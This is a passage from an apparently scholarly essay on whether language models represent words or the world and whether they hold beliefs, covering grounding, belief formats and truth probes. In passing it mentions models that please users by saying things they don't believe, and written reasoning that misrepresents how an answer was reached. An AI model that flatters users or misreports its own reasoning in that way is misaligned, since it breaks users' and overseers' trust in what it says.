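Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either the real relations or the statistics of the text more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. This requires cases where the relations and the statistics differ. For example, the capitals of Australia and Nigeria are Canberra and Abuja, but "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos". Improvement would mean higher probabilities for the words that actually follow if the model has only learned to predict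 text, and more true answers if its later training rewarded accuracy.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière approach the same question through an older problem. In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people take them to mean. He compared the program to someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary and finds that each string of symbols leads only to more strings. Language models compute with vectors, but if those vectors reflect only relations between tokens, they seem just as cut off from the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding":

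| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and representations from perception or movement | "Football" and the sight of a pitch |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Asking someone to rephrase an unclear remark |
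| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | A medical program that looks up symptoms in its database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Relational grounding only connects words to other words. Sensorimotor grounding connects one representation to another, so we would still need to explain what makes the image of a pitch about pitches. Søgaard's proposal faces the same difficulty, because a vision model's vectors are also representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant, but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

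In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who write texts live in the world and are affected by it. People also learn about some things indirectly, such as quarks and ancient cities, through instruments and books.

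Williams doubts that words carry enough information for this, since people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come. The word "coconut" in a message is indeed poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. But thousands of texts together can carry information about where coconuts grow and how hard their shells are, which seems to be enough for Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition.

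For the second condition, they rely mainly on later training that rewards accuracy. They argue that internal states persist through this training because the information in those states helps the model give true answers. But a state might also persist because nothing in the training changed it. Developers could check this by continuing to train a model with rewards unrelated to geography. If the geometry of places survived this training just as well, its survival under rewards for accuracy would be weak evidence of selection.

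In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that such a controller represents something simple, such as temperature, because they don't claim that a system with contents must have a mind or understand language.

### What predicting text can select for

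Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that the first version of their paper already allowed this in limited domains. Board games are the clearest case. As Millière and Buckner report, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Other researchers later found that linear probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When these researchers changed the activations so that a probe read a different colour on one square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

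This is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board. But in Othello, the list of moves determines the state of the board, so the case doesn't show whether a network represents the text or the world when the two don't match. Texts about Poland don't determine its capital, as the example of Kraków shows. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that Othello-GPT relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent method for tracking the board.

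Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calculates which differences in the world an ideal predictor of text needs to track. Suppose the world could be in either of two equally likely states, and let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities of the next token in each. A predictor that doesn't distinguish the states can do no better than use their average, M. Its extra loss is

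½ KL(P₁ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₂ ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) is the average cost of using M when the true probabilities are P. For example, suppose that in the first state "Warsaw" follows a certain phrase 90 per cent of the time and "Kraków" 10 per cent, and that in the second state these figures are reversed. The average is 50 per cent for each word, and using it costs about 0.53 bits whenever the phrase occurs. If the phrase occurs once in a million tokens, there is very little to gain from distinguishing the states. If people write the same things in both states, there is nothing to gain at all.

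Dalla Riva proves more generally that the simplest encoding with no extra loss preserves every distinction that makes a difference to the training text, and no others. Training a model to predict text can therefore reward it for tracking facts about the world, but only as far as those facts affect what people write. The proof concerns an ideal predictor, and real training may not produce one. The proof also does not answer Williams's worry about by-products, because an encoding that preserves these distinctions might have the function of tracking only the text. The paper's experiments with small networks don't address this worry either, since the "world states" they distinguish are the languages of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

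### Cameras, robots and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model's contents to concern the world. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model that turns spoken commands into instructions for a robot doesn't gain new contents just because the robot moves.

In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière keep this view but say the most interesting systems have changed. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and its movements together. In their view, training selects at least some internal states in these models because they help the robot bring about certain results in the world. In Williams's terms, success could then be putting a cup on a shelf rather than producing a sentence. But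 if training only rewards a robot for copying recorded movements, success means matching the recording, and we could ask again whether the model represents the cup or only patterns in the recordings.

When a system uses tools, it is unclear whether the content belongs to the language model, a planning component, the whole system at one moment, or a process that lasts many steps. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their contents from different histories. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków after a model was trained. The model still associates Poland with Warsaw, but a search tool retrieves a page that names the new capital. The retrieved text carries information that the model's weights lack, and the system may answer correctly even though no component learned the answer in training.

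### A model of appropriate text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that what a map or scientific model represents depends on norms of appropriate use, and not just on what each user takes it to represent. For example, someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels is misusing it, because it is still a map of Lisbon. Ruyant applies the same idea to language models and concludes that they represent text.

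Ruyant gives three reasons to think that language models represent text rather than the world. Tokens are often pieces of words, as when a tokeniser cuts "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these pieces don't stand for parts of anything in the world. Developers train the models on text instead of direct data about the world. Developers also call them models of language. On Ruyant's view, each model represents a class of texts that its developers consider appropriate. They help define this class by removing insults and low-quality pages from the training data, and later by rewarding the kinds of answers they want from an assistant. He considers a conversation with a chatbot an imaginary member of this class, so he thinks we should treat it as fiction. He notes that Mallory also argued in 2023 that chatbots are fictions.

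The point about tokens applies to a model's inputs and outputs, but not to everything in between. The concept-copying heads that Feucht and colleagues found can copy the meaning of a whole word that the tokeniser has split into pieces. Training on text doesn't show that the contents concern only words, because a historian who knows about ancient Rome only from texts can still write about Rome. The name "language model" describes what developers first train these networks to do, but the networks may come to do more.

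Ruyant also says we shouldn't regard made-up answers as defects, because developers don't design language models to be accurate about the world. But he includes factual constraints among those that define appropriate text. If developers reward accuracy, a false answer about Poland's capital doesn't meet their standard.

Ruyant's main conclusion is still compatible with Williams's, because Ruyant asks what a model represents for its users, while Williams asks what its internal states represent for the model's own processing. A speechwriter's job is to produce appropriate speeches, but she may consult a map to get the places right. Similarly, a model could represent appropriate text for its users and still use internal representations of cities to produce that text. Mallory can therefore treat chatbot conversations as fictions and also hold that the network contains representations in several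 formats.

### Words in one format, the world in another

One network could contain some representations of words and others of the world. A nominal code for copying random tokens would be about words, while an analogue code that helps the model determine whether Perth is closer to Jakarta or Sydney might be about locations. But a representation's format doesn't always determine its subject matter. Haiku probably uses a structural representation to compare line lengths, but that representation is still about text. A nominal label that links Bob to Thailand might stand for the person or only for the word "Bob".

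To show that a model has both kinds of content, researchers could ask it to answer questions about places truthfully and to continue a text by someone who confuses famous cities with capitals. They would then find two vehicles in different formats and adjust each in the two ways Williams suggests, by fitting it more closely to the real capitals and, separately, to patterns in text. If one vehicle represents the world, fitting it to the real capitals should improve the truthful answers more than fitting it to patterns in text does. If the other represents how people use words, fitting it to those patterns should make the continuations more realistic, while fitting it to the real capitals should help less.

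The model's mistakes could provide further evidence. Millière and Buckner describe how to check whether an internal misrepresentation caused an error. When a model chooses the wrong verb form, for example, researchers can check whether a probe decodes the wrong number for the subject, correct the activation, and see whether the verb changes. They could do the same when a model names Sydney as Australia's capital. However, the state behind that answer is wrong only if it represents which city is the capital. If it represents which city people mention most often with Australia, it may be accurate. Researchers therefore need an independent reason to prefer one of these contents, and the two tasks above could help provide it.

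A third possibility, suggested by Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that a model's contents may be partly "alien", meaning that they track features of the world that matter for prediction but don't match human concepts. A direction in activation space might track some mixture of location, trade and history that helps predict what people write about a city, rather than longitude or a simple pattern in text. Researchers who compare only two candidate maps would miss this, so they should also check whether some other quantity explains the model's successes and failures better than either map.

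If Williams and Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that content depends on training history, even a complete set of interventions might not settle what the contents are. Suppose developers make two copies of one model and continue training them, rewarding the first for true answers and the second for imitating typical writers. If both copies kept the same geometry of places and used it in the same operations, the geometry would have the same format in both but could still differ in content. Training might have preserved it in the first copy partly because it was accurate about places, and in the second only because it matched what people write. Researchers would therefore also need records of the training, including which answers were rewarded and whether those rewards strengthened the parts of the network that use the geometry.

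## Whether belief requires a particular format

Even if a model represents the Eiffel Tower and Paris themselves, and not just the words for them, it may not believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A belief has to be true or false. A token number stands for a word, and a direction in activation space might stand for height or for being French, but neither is true or false. A representation can also be true or false without being a belief, since we can imagine that the tower is in Rome without believing it.

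Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the question of which proposition a system represents from the question of what attitude it takes toward that proposition. A proposition is what a sentence says. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, its content could be "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". And if we know that the system represents a war as having broken out, we still don't know whether it believes this, wants it or is only supposing it. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes.

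### From parts to something true or false

Suppose one text puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the Colosseum in Rome, and another swaps the two cities. If a model only added up its vectors for the two buildings and the two cities, it would get the same total for both texts. A list of active features would also be the same. To tell the texts apart, the model needs some way to tie each building to its city.

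The binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt found can show which things go together, but content that can be true or false must also specify how those things are related. Chalmers describes a later method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that builds on these labels. One probe finds names in the activations, such as "Greg", another finds countries, such as "Italy", and a third checks which name is bound to which country. The method then reports LivesIn(Greg, Italy), but the researchers supply the relation "lives in" themselves. If a text said where Greg was born as well as where he lives, a label shared by "Greg" and "Italy" wouldn't show which of these facts it recorded.

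A network can supply the missing part in different ways. It might add a vector for "is in Paris" to the running vector at "Eiffel Tower", so that the position supplies the subject. A thermometer hanging in a kitchen works the same way, since nothing in its column of liquid refers to the kitchen, but we can read the kitchen's temperature from it because of where it hangs. Or an attention head used only for locations might give a high score to the pair "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris". A network could even have one label for the whole claim, like Revere's lanterns. But a thousand landmarks and a thousand cities allow a million such claims, and learning the label for one would not help the network learn the others.

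So each of Mallory's formats can have content that is true or false, if the surrounding operations supply whatever the vehicle leaves out. Sentences do this by joining a subject to a predicate, and philosophers disagree about whether such joining is a further kind of representation. In his 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea argues that it isn't structural representation. If it were, the relation between "that orange" and "is round" would have to represent a relation between the orange and roundness, presumably that of having a property. But the orange, roundness and that relation could all exist even if the orange were square. We would then need another relation to unite these three, then another, and so on, a problem known as Bradley's regress.

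Heemskerk and Piccinini, in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, reply that we can understand representation without solving this metaphysical puzzle. Whatever unites an orange with its roundness, the sentence "The orange is round" is true if the orange is round and false otherwise, and the same pattern holds for any other subject and predicate. They think this is enough of a match between the relation in the sentence and the relation in the world.

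Shea also has a fallback argument. On a contour map, closely spaced lines mean a steep slope, so the mapmaker can't also use their spacing to show the colour of the ground. Joining subjects to predicates involves hardly any such restriction. Heemskerk and Piccinini accept the difference but consider it one of degree. Being inside something, for example, is a more restricted relation than being above it, and predication is at the unrestricted end of the range.

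If Heemskerk and Piccinini are right, a model with structural representations may not need a format beyond Mallory's three to form sentence-like contents, whereas on Shea's view it could have all three and still be unable to form them. For a trained network, it is more useful to ask how general a mechanism is than whether to call it structural. An attention head that links landmarks to cities can help represent that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but not that it is made of iron or that it isn't for sale. A mechanism that could handle all three would perform the function of predication.

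### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a language model might have no beliefs even though it carries information we can use. We can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. This is their objection to the obvious argument that models have beliefs because they know things, such as the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it.

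They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make some of those states beliefs. They answer that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not defective just because you aren't, but believing it would be defective because the belief is false, even if it made you more confident in the kitchen.

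On their account, a model that has only learned to predict text doesn't meet this condition. Its internal states are supposed to help it assign the right probabilities to the next token. It might do this by representing the world accurately, but a simpler, inaccurate representation that led to equally good predictions would also meet this standard. Like Williams, Hofweber and colleagues think that rewarding truthful answers can change the standard, so that internal states are supposed to be true and become beliefs. They also mention selecting the original training text for this purpose, or connecting the model to the world in some other way.

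Whether a model has beliefs affects how we evaluate its mistakes. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster isn't, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. If a model has no beliefs, contradictions among its states may be a nuisance to its users, but they aren't failures of rationality.

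The argument about text prediction assumes that a part of a system can be judged only by its contribution to the whole. The heart seems to be a counterexample. It helps an animal survive and reproduce, but a heart that pumps badly is defective even if the animal happens to live a long life. Similarly, if training preserved a state because it tracked where things are, that state might be defective when it gets a location wrong, even if the mistake doesn't harm the model's predictions. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that training on text selects for useful states whether or not they are accurate. In discussing content, Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, asks whether accuracy explains why a given state survived, and the answer may differ from one state to another.

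Whether a state should be judged by its truth can also depend on how the network uses it on a given occasion. If a user asks for a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model may form an activation that links the two. That activation isn't defective in the story, but it would be if the model were giving travel advice. Its format is the same in both cases, so knowing the format doesn't tell us whether the standard of truth applies.

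### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor held that belief requires a particular format. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later work, he argued that to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is to have a mental sentence with that meaning, in a place where it can guide reasoning and action. Wanting the tower to be in Paris would involve the same sentence in a different role. These mental sentences aren't in English or any other spoken language, but they have parts that can recur in other sentences, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. That would explain how someone can reason from "the tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France" to "the tower is in France". The same step works for anything that fits the pattern "a is in b, b is in c, so a is in c".

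In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) defend an updated version of the language-of-thought hypothesis. They list six features that tend to occur together in such a language: separate constituents, roles that stay the same whatever fills them, predicates that take arguments, logical operators such as "not" and "or", availability for many kinds of inference, and abstract contents. They find evidence for this cluster in human perception and reasoning, in infants, and in other animals. They make an empirical claim about how minds work, and they accept that minds also use other formats.

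On this view, a model could have all three of Mallory's formats and no beliefs, because labels, scales and comparisons needn't include anything that works like "not" or "or". But these formats could form a sentence-like code, with labels as names and links between positions as grammar. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that Wu and colleagues (2025) trained on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another, as in "a = 7, b = a, c = b". The transformer used shallow shortcuts at first but eventually learned to follow such chains whatever the variables and values were.

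Fodor's view allows for the network doing this with vectors, since his 1988 argument with Pylyshyn left open that a neural network could explain systematic thought by implementing a traditional symbolic system. For models trained on ordinary text, the evidence is more mixed. Millière and Buckner cite a finding by Kim and colleagues (2025) that what a language model has learned about the world can override its general procedure for syllogisms when the two conflict. That is compatible with a language of thought, though, since people also accept bad arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable.

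Daniel Dennett raised a well-known objection in the 1970s. In his example, a programmer said that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful and accurate description of how the program played, but nothing in the program corresponded to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". Fodor replied that a system can follow a rule without representing it, but must explicitly represent the content it applies the rule to, such as the current position of the queen.

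The reply works well for chess but is harder to apply to information stored in a language model's weights. When nobody is asking about the Eiffel Tower, the model has no activation that represents the tower's location, only weights that would produce one if someone asked. Fodor could say that the stored belief is just a disposition to form the mental sentence when it is needed. In that case, only the activations have to be sentence-like.

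### Maps to steer by

In 1929, Frank Ramsey described a basic kind of belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". David Armstrong took up the idea in the 1970s, and David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson later defended it as an alternative to Fodor's view. A map can place the Eiffel Tower in Paris by putting a dot inside an outline, without a predicate. If the outline of Paris is inside the outline of France, the map also places the tower in France without a further mark. The map is true or false as a whole and in its parts, but there is no single correct way to divide it into separate claims. On this view, there may be no answer to how many beliefs someone has about Paris.

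Maps can also explain some of what Fodor wanted sentences to explain. If a system of maps can show the tower west of the Louvre, it can also show the Louvre west of the tower. In *Thinking with Maps* (2007), Elisabeth Camp argues that a creature could therefore think systematically without a language-like code.

This view fits best with pluralism about formats, because an ordinary map combines all three formats that Mallory describes. The names are nominal, the tints that darken with altitude are analogue, and the distances between dots are structural. A model with all three formats could have map-like beliefs, provided it uses them to guide what it does. Activations that encode each city's longitude aren't enough, because they amount to a list of coordinates until some operation compares them.

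The main objection is that maps can't express much of what we believe. A map can't easily show that the tower is either in Paris or in Lyon, or that no tower in France is taller. Mapmakers can add a symbol for absence, and a thinker could represent a disjunction with two maps, one for each possibility. But the more such devices we add, the more the system resembles a language. Camp accepts that these limits restrict what a creature that thinks in maps can think about, but she doesn't think they prevent it from thinking. Millière and Buckner describe a similarly permissive view of reasoning, on which an animal can draw inferences from mental maps or models using reliable rules of thumb rather than logic.

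Some evidence suggests that language models don't store facts in this way. Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored individual activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from those near the output, the most important were in the middle layers. Chalmers reports that such a layer can also be edited so that the model answers "Rome" instead. The edited model advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

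If we move the Eiffel Tower's dot on a map from Paris to Rome, we can see the change whether we look up the tower or the city. The edited model seems more like a card index in which someone has changed the card for "Eiffel Tower" but not the card for "Rome". The edit itself might have caused this asymmetry, but Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry after ordinary training. Models that had learned "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". But when the statement was in the prompt, the models could use it in both directions. A model may therefore store a fact in its weights in only one direction and still form a more map-like representation in its activations.

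### Patterns of behaviour

On a third view, no internal format is necessary, because having a belief depends on how a system behaves or would behave. Dennett thought that a system believes something if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to fit a pattern of dispositions to behave in certain ways and to have certain feelings and other experiences. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will typically say so when asked, book a trip to Paris to see it, and be surprised to learn otherwise. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has also proposed an engineered notion, "belief*", which avoids questions about consciousness.

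Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, emphasise that on such views having beliefs requires having desires, and vice versa. They cite Robert Stalnaker, who defined each in terms of the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief were true. On this account, a model without goals would have no beliefs either, however accurate its internal maps.

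Having all three of Mallory's formats doesn't show whether a model believes anything. A model with only one format but the same dispositions would have the same beliefs. The formats might still explain why a model's dispositions are patchy. The edited GPT-J gives travel advice as if the tower were in Rome but doesn't mention the tower when it completes a sentence about Rome. For Schwitzgebel, this could be an in-between case, with no simple yes or no answer about what the model believes.

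A classic objection is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would have the dispositions of a thoughtful speaker without having any thoughts. No table of that size could exist, so the example is little help in judging real systems. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't such machines, because they have a limited capacity to memorise and produce text that wasn't in their training data.

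Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. If a small change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal based on one set of beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so the agent playing chess with you has no interest in the poetry that another agent wrote yesterday. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variation, in which case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

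The first reply works better for changes of task than for changes of wording. If a model gives different answers to two versions of the same question, we could assign each answer to a different agent, but we would then have no way to predict what the next agent will say. The second reply makes the view less attractive, because if a model's words don't reveal its beliefs, we have to infer them from other behaviour. Chalmers's position seems more reasonable. He points out that models answer many questions the same way however we ask, which suggests a belief, and a false one if the answer is consistently wrong. Where the answer depends on the prompt, we have less reason to attribute a belief.

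Another worry is that producing text leaves too little room for action. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that much human action also consists of producing text, and that some models now control robots. They also describe coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a bug is in one file and wants the tests to pass. But users set its goals, and by default it starts each session without memories of earlier ones. Its behaviour may also reflect competing influences, such as its training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, rather than one set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave the question open.

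### The right role in any format

Representationalists agree with Fodor that a belief is an internal state, but they needn't hold that it is sentence-like. On a more permissive version of the view, a state with the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is a belief if it has the right role in the rest of the system. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what this role would involve in a language model.

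Researchers look inside models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief depend on what people want. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident that it will rain. We ask her to announce a confidence x and promise her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² if it doesn't. Given her confidence, she can expect 79 cents if she announces 0.7, but only 75 if she announces 0.5 and 70 if she announces 1, so she does best by being honest. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But we can inspect and change a model's activations much more precisely than we can a person's brain.

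Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for an internal tag that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses in deciding what to write. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tag is mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to be right | "Easy to verify online" may match "true" on every test sentence |
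| Coherence | The tag respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when we rephrase a claim | "True in this novel" can be just as coherent |
| Uniformity | One method reads the tag in every subject area | The tag might have no effect on what the model writes |
| Use | The model relies on the tag as it would on a belief | We often don't know what the model is trying to achieve |

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement resembles how we would interpret a speaker of an unknown language. We would start with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than monetary policy, and assume that she is right about them. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs. They chose truth because it is easier to test and does more to explain a model's success.

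Coherence also requires a property called richness, which means that the tag has to work for combinations of claims. If the tag gives a probability of 0.9 to "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it should give about 0.1 to the negation, and no more than 0.9 to the claim that the tower is in Paris and Proust was French.

Their example of use shows how an experimenter can deal with unknown goals by specifying the goal in the prompt. This matters because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker but lead the two to say different things. The prompt says that it is raining and that you don't want to get wet, and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose we push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which gives some protection, it is behaving as though it had one false belief. If it recommends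 the apple, we might suspect that we have damaged its reasoning.

On this view, a model with several formats could have beliefs in any of them, and we would have to check the role of each state separately. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps and uses a fairly accurate count of the characters in a line. But if only the line-breaking mechanism can use the count, it is more like the states that help us see depth than like a belief. The philosopher Stephen Stich called such states "subdoxastic" in 1978, partly because they are largely cut off from our other reasoning.

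The requirement of richness therefore restores part of Fodor's demand. A code for temperature can't by itself express "it isn't hot, or the heating is on", so a network has to convert the temperature into something it can combine with other contents. A system whose only codes are isolated scales can't fill the role of belief, though that role doesn't require a particular format.

The main objection to the role view is that we can't identify the right role without knowing what the model wants. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that even on Fodor's picture, beliefs can't be separated entirely from desires. They note that instability is a problem here too, since a state that guides behaviour under some prompts but not others may not count as a belief. But they think representationalists are better placed to make progress, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals and can find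 out what each state does. Experiments like the one with the umbrella partly answer the objection, since they supply the goal and test only the belief.

### Several formats and one tag

Pluralism about formats threatens the uniformity condition more than any other. Suppose a model links the Eiffel Tower to Paris with an attention score, checks that 36 + 59 = 95 by comparing positions on circles, and uses a label shared by "Bob" and "Thailand" to track where Bob lives. It may get all three right without having a single direction that represents truth.

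However, contents in different formats can carry a tag in the same format, just as documents in twenty languages can carry the same customs stamp. A model might reach its verdicts in several formats and then record them all in one, much as Llama-3.1-8B converts months into ordinary numbers before adding. A probe for truth would then succeed only if researchers applied it after the conversion.

Researchers shouldn't look for the common tag too near the output. If we ask a model whether a claim is true, its final activation has to favour "yes" or "no", whatever the claim is about. This uniformity comes from the question and shows only what the model is about to say, which may be a lie. A tag for belief should also be present when the model uses a claim to write code or plan a trip, without being asked whether the claim is true.

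If there is no common tag, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that the model has beliefs in some sense but no single representation of belief. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it lets us read beliefs on new subjects, including those where we don't know the answer ourselves. A lack of uniformity would therefore show that a model's beliefs are hard to measure, not that it has none. We wouldn't deny that people have beliefs if neuroscientists found that the brain marks truths about places differently from truths about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence against uniformity from truth probes, which the next section discusses.

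Herrmann and Levinstein also expect the uniformity condition to take a different form as methods improve. For example, probes work better at later layers when claims are logically more complex, perhaps because a model evaluates "A" and "B" before it evaluates "A and B". A method that predicts the right layer from a sentence's structure could count as uniform even though the tag appears at different layers for different sentences.

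A pluralist could extend this idea by asking for a method that first identifies the format and then applies the right way of reading it. But any collection of separate probes could then count as one method if we listed which to use for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein rule out the simplest case by saying that a direction that reverses from one subject to another requires a different decoding method. Researchers could guard against the problem more generally by fixing the rules for each format in advance and testing them on a new subject. If a rule for reading links between landmarks and cities also worked for rivers and the seas they flow into, it would have the kind of generality that uniformity is meant to secure.

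### Writing a log of thoughts

Chalmers thinks we can identify attitudes in a system that has no language of thought. He proposes "thought logging", which would produce a running list of what a system believes, wants and supposes. In his example of a chess program, the log would record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

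To cover other formats, he introduces generalised propositional attitudes. A mouse's map of its surroundings can represent them truly or falsely without being made of sentences, and we can specify its content as a spatial structure or as the set of possible situations that fit it. He even allows that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, though it may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Researchers can therefore study a model's goals and how it represents the world without first settling whether it has a mind.

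Current methods provide only parts of a log of a model's beliefs and goals. Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which about 100 are active at a time. The autoencoder might show that the features for *Australia* and *hot* are both active, but not whether the model represents Australia as hot. There are too many propositions for each to have its own feature. Published work on sparse autoencoders also doesn't clearly distinguish beliefs from goals. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes states goals, but it can leave out or misrepresent what led to an answer.

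Degrees of belief raise a further difficulty. Hofweber and colleagues propose to derive them from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street doubt we can infer a model's confidence in a proposition from the probability of a token. A model could continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" 70 per cent of the time and with "France" or "the" the rest of the time without having any doubt about where the tower is.

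William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a deeper objection in 1989. They trained a small network to classify sentences such as "dogs have fur" as true or false, and it stored everything it had learned in the same set of weights. We normally assume that one belief can cause an action while another belief that could have caused it plays no part. Their network seemed to have no separate states that could differ in this way. They concluded that if our minds work like this network, we have no beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

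Chalmers answers that attitudes can help explain a system that isn't built around them. Intervention experiments allow a stronger answer, at least for activations. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a network would store in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are active at a particular time. Feng and Steinhardt could change which city a model assigned to Alice without erasing what it represented about either country. A model may therefore have separate occurrent states even if the facts in its weights overlap too much to separate.

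The log would be in sentences, which creates a problem when the vehicle is more like a map. Researchers could use the activations for a thousand cities to calculate which of any two is closer to a third, and write down hundreds of millions of claims, but the model may never have made most of these comparisons. By Mallory's criterion, a log of occurrent attitudes should include only the comparisons that some operation makes and later processing uses. The others might count as dispositional beliefs if the model would make those comparisons when asked. Chalmers allows that some contents may need a new notation, and the most accurate log entry for a map-like state might be a drawing.

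## What internal tests for belief have found

Most attempts to find beliefs inside a language model have been searches for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Such a direction could be the common tag that Herrmann and Levinstein describe if it also meets their conditions.

### Building a truth probe

Researchers build a truth probe much as they would build one for grammatical number, but they use simple statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Kenya". They record an activation near the end of each statement, often at the full stop. To find a direction, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, subtracted one average from another:

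θ = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements)

We score a new statement with activation x by taking the dot product (x − μ) · θ, where μ is the average of all the activations. We classify the statement as true if the score is positive.

Researchers then test the probe on new topics, since a probe fitted to cities may only have learned something about cities. They often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

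Marks and Tegmark also intervene on the model by adding their probe's direction, θ, to the activations for a false statement and checking whether the model becomes more likely to call it true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) report in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that this probe transferred well between sets of statements, and that adding its direction raised the probability of the answer "true" more than adding the directions from two other methods did.

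### Why early probes failed on "not"

One of those other methods, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced, needs no labels. It uses pairs of statements in which one denies the other, and looks for a probe that gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a low value of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities close to 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 to a sentence and 0.1 to its negation has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. A probe for "most people would agree with this" could have just as low a loss as a probe for truth, because that property also switches when we negate a sentence.

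In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier probes on negated sentences. Millière and Buckner report that probes fitted to ordinary statements did worse than chance on their negations. The probes had apparently learned a feature that only correlates with truth, such as being the kind of simple positive sentence that appears on Wikipedia.

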